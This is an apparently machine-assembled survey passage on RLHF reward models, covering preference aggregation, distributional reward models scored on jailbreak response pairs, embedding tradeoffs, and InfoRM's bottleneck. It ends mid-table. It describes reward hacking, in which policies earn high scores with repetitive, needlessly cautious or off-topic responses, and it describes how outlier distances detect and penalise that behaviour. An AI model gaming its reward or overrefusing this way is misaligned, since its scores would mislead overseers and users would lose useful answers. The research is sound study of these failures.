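Noise in the labels can help, because people with weak preferences choose inconsistently and people with strong ones don't. Suppose each annotator in the 60/40 example follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring A with probability σ(1) in the majority and σ(−10) in the minority. The outcome then changes, as it does again if every preference is a hundred times weaker:

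| Annotators | Share choosing A | Fitted gap, A minus B | Mean utility, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, preferences of 1 and 10 | 60% | +0.41 | −3.4 |
| Noise, preferences of 1 and 10 | 43.9% | −0.25 | −3.4 |
| Noise, preferences of 0.01 and 0.1 | 49.2% | −0.034 | −0.034 |

In the second row B wins, but by much less than the gap in mean utility. In the third row the two gaps match. The function σ is almost a straight line near zero, so averaging people's choice probabilities there is nearly the same as averaging their utilities. Farther from zero it flattens, so a preference of 10 counts for hardly more than a preference of 5.

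Siththaranjan and colleagues give a different condition, under which at least the order of the responses is correct. Each person's utility for a response may differ from the average, but these differences must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. That distribution must also meet a mild technical requirement, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because people disagree far more about the grant information than about other content.

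When a single score ranks responses wrongly, it tends to favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of people reading summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have a mean utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But if annotators always choose the summary they value more, medium wins two-thirds of its comparisons with either rival. With Bradley–Terry noise in their choices, it still wins 50.3% of the time. Its lead in score is then tiny and would matter only under strong optimisation.

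In a more realistic test, the same researchers relabelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset as if three groups with different preferences for response length had judged it, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the result. An ordinary reward model agreed with the groups' average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three groups agreed on raised this to 93.9%. Averaging caused a modest loss, at least for this invented disagreement about length.

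Losses can be much larger in the worst case. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the best achievable average utility with the average a trained policy delivers. They scale utilities from 0 to 1 and let η measure how reliably annotators choose what they prefer. If nothing limits how far the policy can move from the base policy, the best achievable average can be about η times what RLHF delivers when η is large. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio much below η/2. When a KL limit keeps the policy near the base policy, the worst-case ratio for RLHF grows exponentially with η. These bounds come from populations chosen to make the method fail, so they don't predict typical losses.

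### Helpful or harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case in which the hidden context was the labelling criterion. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs of chatbot responses by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Reward models trained on both parts could initially identify the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were written to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer indicated which criterion applied.

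The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both. They then used these reward models to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one, and the "jailbreak rate" was the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher.

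| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

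With both kinds of label, the single score was still higher for the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs. A harmful response often answers the question, which counts as helpful under the helpfulness labels, and a single score cannot show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

The last four rows use distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that response a beats response b is

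Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. To measure hidden context, the researchers calculated what share of the total variation in scores came from differences between the responses' means. For the mean-and-variance version this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 with both. The ten-level version showed the same pattern (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41). The method had therefore detected the conflict without being told which criterion lay behind any label.

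When responses were ranked by their average predicted scores, the reward models that predict a distribution favoured harmful responses slightly more often than the single-score model did. The safety improvement came from the cautious rule, which ranks each response by the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below. This rule marks down anything people disagree about, which helps with jailbreaks but could also mark down the Pell Grant information. The researchers compared scores and did not train policies, and because they used a 2023 model and 187 pairs, the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

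The method did less well on real disagreements between annotators. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that the original mean-and-variance method predicted individual annotators' choices only 53.3% of the time. Their revised version used ties and the strength of each preference, and accounted for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. It reached 66.4%, about the same as an ordinary reward model. They also tested how well each model separated disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The original method scored 0.549 and the revised one 0.615, while single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

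Part of the difficulty is that comparisons do not uniquely determine the distributions. In the noiseless 60/40 example, a mean gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 3.95 fits the data as well as a gap of 0.1 with a deviation of 0.395. Both favour A, so the predicted mean is not the mean utility. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses the identification problem by adding coarse labels of each response's quality.

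A single mean and variance also can't represent two opposed camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows the predicted distribution to have several peaks, and finds them more often where annotators disagree more. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and actual disagreement when a model sees only the item people rated. Its models often underestimated how strongly opinions were opposed. Later work supports the idea that a reward model can learn where people disagree, though not yet very accurately.

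### Shared and individual bias

Some of what annotators bring to their labels is common to all of them, and some is personal. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, separate the two in a variant of direct preference optimisation. They choose an attribute, such as length, and set δ(y) to 1 if a response has it and 0 if not. Annotator k then prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂) + θ_k · (δ(y₁) − δ(y₂))),

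where θ_k is that person's bias towards the attribute. Each θ_k is the sum of the average bias θ̄ and a personal deviation ε_k. The shared part, θ̄ · δ(y), depends only on the response, so ordinary training can absorb it into the reward as if it were quality. The personal part, ε_k · δ(y), depends on who is judging. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no policy can express it without that information, unless all the deviations are zero.

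They tested this on responses signed with first names, using 60 simulated annotators with known biases. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters signed with a woman's name 50% of the time before preference training, 96% after ordinary DPO, and about 55% with the bias terms added. One version of the method had a single bias term per attribute, and another added a personal deviation for each of the 60 annotators. The deviations allowed the method to predict each annotator's votes, but the two versions produced almost identical policies, as the theorem implies.

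Personal differences can still distort the shared part. Two groups of annotators favoured names coded as Black, and a third tended to disfavour them. The average bias was 1.13 in log-odds, but the bias measured from their votes was only 0.70, because averaging choices shrinks strong preferences, as in the 60/40 example. The correction therefore removed 81% of this bias, compared with 89% of the gender bias.

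The labels alone can't show that a shared preference is a bias. If everyone favours longer answers, they may share a bias towards length, or longer answers may be better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that both explanations fit the votes equally well, so someone has to decide which attributes should not count.

### Why a larger network does not help

A larger reward model would not change the result in the 60/40 example. The best possible gap is 0.41 for any network that sees only the prompt and the responses, and extra parameters can only bring the fitted gap closer to it. The single-score models that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref included public ones of 27 and 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.494 and 0.400 at spotting disputed pairs. The revised distributional model did better with 8 billion. (This is not a clean test of size, because the models had different training data.)

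Capacity matters when the text contains clues about the context. The original HH-RLHF prompts revealed which criterion applied, and the reward models used this information. If a student mentions their family's income when asking about college, a network that can connect income to the relevance of the Pell Grant can score the information about it differently for that student. After the random relabelling, no network could have recovered the criterion, whatever its size.

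When the text contains no such clues, developers can instead record something about the annotator. Shirali and colleagues show that developers can estimate how much preferences vary, and partially correct DPO, if they know only which pairs of labels came from the same person. With separate reward weights for each user, developers can average the estimated utilities, or combine them by another rule, before training a shared policy. That policy will still give everyone the same compromise unless it receives information about the user.

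### The case for a single score

Shirali and colleagues point out that a shared policy is necessary when a system can't tell users apart, and may be preferable when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues against aggregation but sets out the main objections to personalisation. Regulators would find it harder to audit models that behave differently for each user. Personal models also cost more and need intimate data, which could be used to manipulate people or to shield them from views they dislike. Gârbacea would therefore personalise tone, length and technical level, but keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone.

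Conitzer and colleagues argue that aggregating input from a wide range of people can also make a system fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. But they want developers to choose the voting rule openly, whereas the usual training procedure applies one implicitly.

Borda count has the advantage of favouring responses that few people strongly object to. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the minority in the 60/40 example strongly preferred a response that harmed others, few people would want that preference to prevail. The claim that B is better in that example also assumes that one person's 10 units and another's 1 unit are on the same scale, which comparisons can't establish.

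The rule also has drawbacks. It tends to favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. It gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, since ranking a close rival last helps their favourite. And it can deprive a minority of something it badly needs in order to spare the majority a small inconvenience, as with the Pell Grants. That may be acceptable for the tone of an answer, but it is much harder to defend when the information determines whether someone can afford college.

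## How finely the reward model's embedding should distinguish responses

A reward model gives responses with the same embedding the same score, so annotators' disagreements can affect it only if its embedding separates the responses they disagree about. A finer embedding lets the scores differ, but the pooled votes may then contain conflicts that no set of scores can fit. Dong and colleagues call this the representation–rationalizability tradeoff. They call preferences "rationalizable" if one score per response can account for all of them.

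### Two parts of the error

Dong and colleagues compare a reward model with an ideal predictor that knows, for every pair of responses, the probability p that a random annotator prefers the first. Even this predictor has some Bradley–Terry loss, because people disagree. The excess loss is the reward model's loss minus the ideal predictor's. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so none of the excess comes from a shortage of data.

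One part of the excess, the embedding loss, comes from distinctions that the embedding discards. When responses share an embedding, the reward model can do no better than predict p̃, the average of p over all the comparisons it cannot distinguish. The embedding loss measures how far the true probabilities p are from these averages.

The other part, the agreement cost, measures how far the averages are from the probabilities that the scores imply. Scores have to be consistent, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. Votes pooled from different people don't have to follow this rule.

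Both distances are KL divergences, here between two probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome:

KL(p ‖ q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Averaged over prompts and pairs of responses, the split is

excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(gap))],

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. The split is exact for any function that turns embeddings into scores. Among comparisons that the embedding cannot distinguish, p̃ and σ(gap) are both constant, and the differences between p and p̃ average to zero, so no third term is left over. The same split holds for direct preference optimisation, with the policy's implicit reward as the score.

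If every response has its own embedding, p̃ equals p and all of the excess loss is agreement cost. If all responses share one embedding, p̃ is 1/2 for every pair, which equal scores fit perfectly, so all of the excess loss is embedding loss.

### A cycle of three responses

Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the last third in the order C, A, B. Then two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 1780s. The three responses also tie under the Borda count.

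Dong and colleagues use a cycle with these probabilities to compare two embeddings. The coarse one gives A and C the same vector. Their scores must then be equal, so the reward model predicts that A beats C half the time, when the true figure is 1/3. The fine embedding gives all three responses different vectors, which removes this problem and exposes another. To predict 2/3 for a pair, the first response must lead the second by ln 2, or about 0.69. Going round the cycle, the three leads would have to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But for any scores at all,

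(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

If all pairs are equally common, the best reward model with the fine embedding gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts 1/2 for every pair. The resulting loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost. The coarse embedding, which merges A and C, leads to the same predictions. B loses to A with probability 2/3 and beats C with probability 2/3, so its average result against the merged pair is also 1/2. The total is again 0.057 per comparison, but all of it is now embedding loss.

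More generally, if the head can be any function, a finer embedding cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the head can still assign the scores it would have assigned with the coarser embedding. The tradeoff is therefore between the two parts of the loss. This matters to a developer because the two parts have different remedies, as missed and averaged-away preferences do. A better backbone reduces embedding loss, and information about who is judging reduces agreement cost.

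A reward model's scores can fail to match the preference probabilities even when the preferred order is clear. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 2/3. To match the first two probabilities, A must score ln 2 above B, and B must score ln 2 above C, which implies that A beats C with probability 4/5. The scores therefore cannot match all three probabilities, but they can still put the responses in the right order, and a policy trained on them would favour A.

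### What changes as the embedding gets finer

The theorems about finer embeddings assume that the embeddings are nested, meaning that each added dimension can split a group of responses with the same embedding but never merges two groups. For example, the first ten coordinates of a vector and the first eleven form nested embeddings.

Under that condition the embedding loss cannot rise. For example, if an embedding cannot distinguish four comparisons with true probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, predicting their average, 0.55, for all of them gives a mean squared error of 0.0725. If a new dimension separates the first two from the last two, the predictions become 0.8 and 0.3 and the error falls to 0.01. A split into two groups with equal averages would leave the error unchanged, but no split can increase it. Dong and colleagues prove this for the mean squared error, e, and the embedding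 loss is always at least 2e. The same reasoning about averages applies to the embedding loss itself.

They also show that merging very similar responses does little harm if people's preferences change gradually. Suppose an annotator's utility changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two texts, and the embedding merges only texts within a distance ε of each other. Then e is at most L²ε²/4, so halving ε divides this limit by four.

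The result for agreement cost is weaker. The proof starts from cycles in which each response beats the next with probability at least 1/2 + δ. Such cycles in the averaged probabilities p̃ force a certain minimum agreement cost. A cycle in the true probabilities with twice that margin must also appear in the averages, unless at least one of the three averages is wrong by more than δ. Putting these together, the weighted share of triples that form cycles in the averages is at least

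C − 3e/δ²,

where C depends on the cycles in the true preferences. As the embedding gets finer, e falls or stays the same, so this lower bound rises or stays the same. For a coarse embedding it is often negative and therefore uninformative. C is at most 1/4 and δ must be below 1/4, which means that the bound can be positive only when the typical error in the averaged probabilities is below about 7 percentage points.

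A finer embedding can reduce the agreement lost by using a single score. Suppose all annotators rank nine responses in the same order, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and almost never misjudge them. A coarse embedding merges the responses into three groups: {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. The first group beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five of nine, and the third beats the first in five of nine. The groups therefore form a cycle even though the annotators agree completely. An embedding that separates all nine responses removes the cycle, so a single score fits. Some of the apparent conflict in a coarse reward model may therefore come from its embedding rather than from the annotators.

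### Training the embedding and the head together

Developers usually train the backbone and the head together, but this is not guaranteed to find the best balance. Dong and colleagues study this training as a loop. In each round, the developer fits the reward model to comparisons among the current responses, then reweights those responses by exp(βr) for the next round. With the embedding held fixed, the change in e between rounds equals a covariance between the error on a pair of responses and the weight that the pair gains. A similar covariance gives the change in the share of triples that form cycles. Fitting the reward does not control the sign of either covariance, so neither e nor the share of cyclic triples is guaranteed to fall.

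If the loop settles, all the responses that still occur must have the same score, because otherwise the reweighting would keep changing the mix. The reward model then no longer ranks them. In a ten-round simulation that began with a constant embedding, the total excess loss and the embedding error grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension.

These results do not cover a single training run on a fixed set of comparisons, in which the backbone and the head jointly reduce the total loss. Each round of the loop also reweights the previous round's responses, so nothing ties the loop to the original base policy. The usual KL penalty would tie every round to that policy, and the loop could then settle with unequal scores.

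### Tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues measured the two parts of the loss on one synthetic dataset and three real ones. The synthetic annotators belonged to several types, whose utilities combined a ranking component, a cyclic component that differed between types, and noise. The embedding for the synthetic data was the first d digits of a random binary code. The real datasets were Jester, which contains people's ratings of jokes; Sushi, which contains people's rankings of kinds of sushi; and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbots' answers in multi-turn conversations. The researchers embedded the jokes, sushi names and answers with small pretrained sentence encoders.

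In all four datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

The reward models in these tests were very simple. The researchers grouped items with the same embedding and fitted one number to each group. For direct preference optimisation, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group. They did not train a language-model policy on any of the rewards, so the experiments do not directly show how the rewards would affect a model's behaviour.

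The tradeoff also does not explain the intermediate minimum, because with nested groups and perfectly fitted scores, the total cannot rise as the embedding gets finer. Any rise must come from how the researchers fitted or estimated the scores. Direct preference optimisation is a clear case, because nobody refitted the implicit rewards to the finer groups. Real reward models are imperfectly fitted too, mostly because they learn from a limited number of comparisons. A fine embedding then gives the head many details that match the labels by chance or only in the training data.

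### Narrowing the embedding on purpose

This is the problem that Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM* (2024), tried to solve. They placed an information bottleneck between the backbone and the score. A bottleneck of this kind is a short, noisy vector S that should keep what is useful for predicting the label and discard the rest. If X is the text of the prompt and responses and Y is the label, the objective is to maximise

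I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y).

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards S for predicting the label. The second penalises it for carrying information about the text that the label does not account for. (The paper writes β for λ.)

Neither term can be computed exactly for long texts, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the objective. For each coordinate of S, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s and draws a random value from that normal distribution. A small second network turns these values into the score. For each labelled pair, training maximises

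log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) − λ · (KL⁺ + KL⁻),

where KL⁺ and KL⁻ measure how far the distributions for the two responses are from standard normal noise. Each coordinate contributes ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). A coordinate that always has m = 0 and s = 1 costs nothing and carries no information.

The KL penalty adds to the loss for every distinction the embedding encodes. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The KL divergence is 0.82 for each response, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.16 to the loss for the pair. Encoding the distinction this way lowers the total loss only if it reduces the average Bradley–Terry loss by more than 0.16.

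Miao and colleagues say the bottleneck removes information irrelevant to human preference, and their main example is length. Policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained on a standard reward model, and refused harmless requests less often. But the objective treats good and bad reasons for a preference alike. If longer answers win more often in the training data, length helps to predict the label, and the first term rewards keeping it. The bottleneck drops cues that improve the prediction too little to outweigh the penalty for keeping them. Length could be one of these cues if it correlates only weakly with the label and other features already explain most of the choices. The bottleneck could equally drop a preference that matters greatly to a small group of annotators but decides few comparisons.

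### What the bottleneck did to the policy

Miao and colleagues used a gold model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, to label comparisons for training proxy reward models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the proxies with PPO. With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels. Adding InfoRM's bottleneck raised the final gold score under those noisy labels more than enlarging a standard reward model did, and larger versions of InfoRM raised it further.

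In a second experiment they trained reward models on the human labels in HH-RLHF. InfoRM and the standard model were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, at 73.7% and 73.6% on helpfulness and 72.7% and 72.3% on harmlessness. The policies trained with them differed far more. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's response 54.5% of the time and the standard policy's 12.0% of the time, with ties in the rest. When the standard policy also had a KL penalty, the figures were 49.0% and 19.5%. The reward models' accuracy on less familiar data was a better indication of this difference. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InfoRM scored 46.9% and the standard model 40.6%.

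They also varied the number of coordinates in the bottleneck and trained a policy with each version. The win rates below are the share of decided comparisons on harmlessness prompts in which GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the policy before training.

| Coordinates in the bottleneck | Win rate of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 60.8% |
| 32 | 66.5% |
| 64 | 71.3% |
| 128 | 75.8% |
| 256 | 72.9% |
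| 512 | 64.8% |

The price λ had a similar effect. The win rate was 70.4% at λ = 0.0001, 75.8% at 0.1 and 54.6% at 2.

These results are much closer to practice than the tests on jokes and sushi because they are based on what a trained policy writes. They support an intermediate width, at least for this model and these prompts, but they do not show why the widest bottlenecks did worse. Miao and colleagues did not look for preference cycles or measure agreement cost, and a wide bottleneck may simply have let through cues that became unreliable once the policy began to write new kinds of response. That explanation also fits the reward models' similar accuracy on familiar data.

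### A warning sign in the narrow embedding

The bottleneck also provided a way to detect reward hacking, in which a policy gains high scores through responses that people would not value. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag responses that were highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. The flagged responses usually lay far from the policy's responses from before training in InfoRM's bottleneck. Responses were more scattered in a standard reward model's embedding, where an unusual position did not reliably indicate hacking.

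Their first measure, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the trained policy's responses into clusters. For each cluster, it multiplies the number of responses by the distance to the earlier policy's nearest response, then sums the products. In one run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between 600 and 700 training steps and then stayed high. A developer could use such a jump to decide when to stop training.

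Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced this index with the Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Here, s is a response's position in the bottleneck, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the positions of the earlier policy's responses. The distance measures a deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. The share of responses that are outliers at the 1% significance level serves as a measure of how severe the hacking is.

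The researchers also penalised the distance during training by having the policy maximise r − γD, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, this one allows unfamiliar wording as long as the response stays in a familiar part of the bottleneck. But it also discourages responses that are unusual because they are better than anything the earlier policy wrote, since distance alone does not distinguish them from hacked ones.

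Miao and colleagues tested the method on four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Without any penalty, InfoRM policies beat policies trained on an unpenalised standard reward model in every comparison, but they did not always beat policies trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty. Against the latter on harmlessness prompts, the InfoRM policy built on Qwen2.5 won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%, and the one built on Llama 3 won 25.1% and lost 27.3%. Adding the distance penalty reversed both results: the Qwen2.5 policy won 33.9% and lost 27.1%, and the Llama 3 policy won 42.1% and lost 18.8%. The narrow embedding was therefore not always enough to prevent hacking on these prompts, and limiting how far the policy moved still mattered. GPT-4 was used both to judge all of these comparisons and to label which responses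 were hacked, so the results depend heavily on its judgments.

### Widening the embedding for image editing

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, improved a reward model by making its embedding more varied. The model scores edited images, judging, for example, whether an editing system told to replace a dog with a rabbit did so and left the background alone. They trained one backbone of 8 billion parameters with two heads. One head learned from human preferences to rank edits. The other learned to explain what was right or wrong with each edit, using 200,000 explanations written by GPT-5. Only the first head runs when the reward model is in use, so scoring takes no more computation than before.

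To measure how varied the embeddings were, Yang and colleagues calculated their effective rank. The usual definition starts from the singular values of a matrix of embeddings, which measure how strongly the embeddings vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares q₁, q₂ and so on, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ).

If the variation is spread equally over ten directions, the effective rank is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variation and a second has 10%, it is about 1.4. Effective rank describes the embeddings of many responses and is different from the rank of a set of per-user rewards.

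| Training | Effective rank | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 | Policy gain, GEdit-Bench | Policy gain, ImageEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 46.9 | 79.2% | 65.2% | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Ranking and plain captions | 78.7 | 82.3% | 67.1% | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Ranking and explanations | 91.8 | 85.1% | 69.3% | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Ranking and shuffled explanations | not reported | 68.3% | 59.2% | +0.49 | +0.15 |

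EditReward-Bench and MMRB2 test how well a reward model's scores agree with human judgements. The last two columns show how much the image-editing model OmniGen2 improved after reinforcement learning with each reward model, from starting scores of 6.42 and 3.44. Three further training runs with the full method gave average gains of 0.95 and 0.48, so the improvement was repeatable.

The first and third effective ranks are consistent with the definition above and the entropies that Yang and colleagues report, but the one for captions is not. Its reported entropy of 4.10 would give an effective rank of about 60 instead of 78.7. The order of the three is the same with either value.

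Shuffling the explanations, so that each was attached to the wrong example, made the reward model worse than one trained without any text. The benefit therefore depended on the explanations being about the right images. A high effective rank would not guarantee such a benefit, because random vectors also have one. Effective rank measures how widely the embeddings vary, but not whether that variation is related to quality.

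### Whether the two findings conflict

InfoRM improved policies by restricting the embedding, and Joint Reward Modeling improved them by enriching it. The two results are compatible, because they concern different parts of the network and different sources of information. InfoRM limits what passes from the backbone to the score. Joint Reward Modeling changes what the backbone represents in the first place. Even the numbers do not clearly point in opposite directions, since InfoRM's best bottleneck had 128 coordinates, which is more than an effective rank of 92 would require. (The models and tasks are too different for a closer comparison.)

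The two methods also had different information. InfoRM learned only from people's choices, without their reasons, so extra capacity in the embedding could also hold misleading cues. The explanations for the edited images named the relevant properties directly, such as a distorted face or an unwanted change to the background.

This fits part of Dong and colleagues' theory, in which distinctions that matter to annotators reduce the embedding loss. The explanations seem to have added such distinctions. Neither practical study tests the other part, the rise in agreement cost, because neither measured how much its annotators' preferences conflicted. A developer could combine the two methods, using explanations to teach the backbone more distinctions and a bottleneck to pass on only those that help predict people's choices.

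## What a linear reward head can read, and which biases can be removed from it

A linear reward head computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, so a feature of a response can affect the score only through that sum. Three claims about a feature need separate tests. Researchers test whether the backbone encodes the feature by fitting a linear probe, a new linear function that predicts the feature from the hidden states. They test whether the head uses the feature by removing it from the sum and checking whether the scores change. They can find out whether the policy responds to the feature only by using the reward model to select responses or train a policy.

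### Correctness in frozen hidden states

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, looked for signs of correctness in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it attempted 3,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a solution and reduced the average to 50 numbers, keeping the directions in which solutions varied most. A linear classifier on these 50 numbers separated correct from incorrect solutions with about 80% accuracy at every layer. The model solves about 47% of such problems in one attempt, so always guessing "incorrect" would be right slightly more than half the time.

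They then built a reward model called SWIFT on the same idea. For each token t, it joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector h_t and applies two linear functions. One gives a token reward r_t. The other, passed through σ, gives a gate g_t between 0 and 1. The score of the whole solution is

R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

If one token has a reward of 2 and a gate of 0.9, and another has a reward of −1 and a gate of 0.1, the score is 1.7, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. With equal gates, the score is a linear function of the average hidden state, much like the probe's. SWIFT trains on labels that mark each solution as correct or incorrect, rather than on comparisons between responses.

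On 500 MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 47.2% of the time with one sample and 62.6% when SWIFT chose among 64. The best of the ordinary reward models, which read the text, reached 53.4%. Averaged over three answering models and three sample counts, SWIFT scored 57.5% on MATH and the best ordinary reward model 52.9%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the averages were closer, at 89.0% and 88.4%. The 88.4% came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same kinds of solutions.

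SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters for this model, while the ordinary reward models have 7 to 13 billion. SWIFT also scores a response with far less time and computation, because the model has already computed the hidden states while writing it. SWIFT can be this small only because those states come from an 8-billion-parameter network. If further training changed that network, its hidden states would change too, and SWIFT's existing weights might no longer work.

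Success at predicting correctness is weak evidence of success at predicting preferences on which people disagree. A maths solution is right or wrong whoever reads it, but when annotators split 60 to 40 between two responses, no function of the hidden states can match more than 60% of their labels. Hidden states also carry information about a model's confidence in its own answer, which helps to predict correctness. There is no obvious equivalent for predicting whether a particular reader would like a warmer tone.

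A reward model can also be trained on preferences with its backbone frozen, so that the comparisons train only the head. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists such a model among its baselines, but its main tables compare only reward models whose backbones were free to adapt. Those results therefore don't show how much freezing the backbone hurts the reward model. In principle, a frozen backbone limits the head to distinctions that were useful in earlier training, while training the backbone as well can strengthen distinctions needed to predict the preference labels.

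The paper's own reward model constrains the head differently. It turns the embedding into many non-negative factors, most of them close to zero, and adds them up with non-negative weights. Training pushes the weights of unhelpful factors towards zero. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the rejected responses are longer and better formatted than the preferred ones, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model on the same 2-billion-parameter backbone. Training also adjusted the backbone, so the head may not account for all of the difference.

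### Removing a direction

Researchers can also correct a reward model after training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does this with five public reward models. Three are from the company Skywork, one built on Llama with 8 billion parameters and two on Qwen3 with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is built on the same Llama model. The fifth is older and weaker, and is built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model.

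For each bias, they collected two groups of responses that differ in one property, such as long and short correct answers to the same questions. The direction of the bias is the difference between the groups' average embeddings, scaled to length one:

p = (h̄₁ − h̄₀) / ‖h̄₁ − h̄₀‖,

where h̄₁ is the average embedding with the property and h̄₀ the average without it. They then subtracted each embedding's component along p:

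h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and at α = 1 nothing is left along p. With a linear head, the edit has the same effect on the scores as a change in the head's weights, because

w·h′ = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h.

In a two-dimensional embedding with head weights w = (2, 1), a short correct answer at (1, 0) scores 2, and a longer version of it at (4, 4) scores 12. Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is p = (0.6, 0.8), and w·p = 2. Removing the component of w along p gives (2, 1) − 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and both answers now score 0.8.

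The edit also changes the weight of any other feature whose direction overlaps with p. Suppose correct answers differ from wrong ones by (1, 0). The original head gives 2 points for correctness, and the edited head gives 0.8. If they instead differed by (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to p, correctness would be worth 1 point before and after the edit. Projection is therefore safest when the backbone encodes the bias in a direction perpendicular to the other features the head uses.

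### Length, in both directions

To measure length bias, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer, and a padded version of the correct answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the short correct ones 171, and the padded ones 477. The table gives the share of problems on which the reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Short correct, before | Long correct, before | Short correct, after | Long correct, after |
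|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
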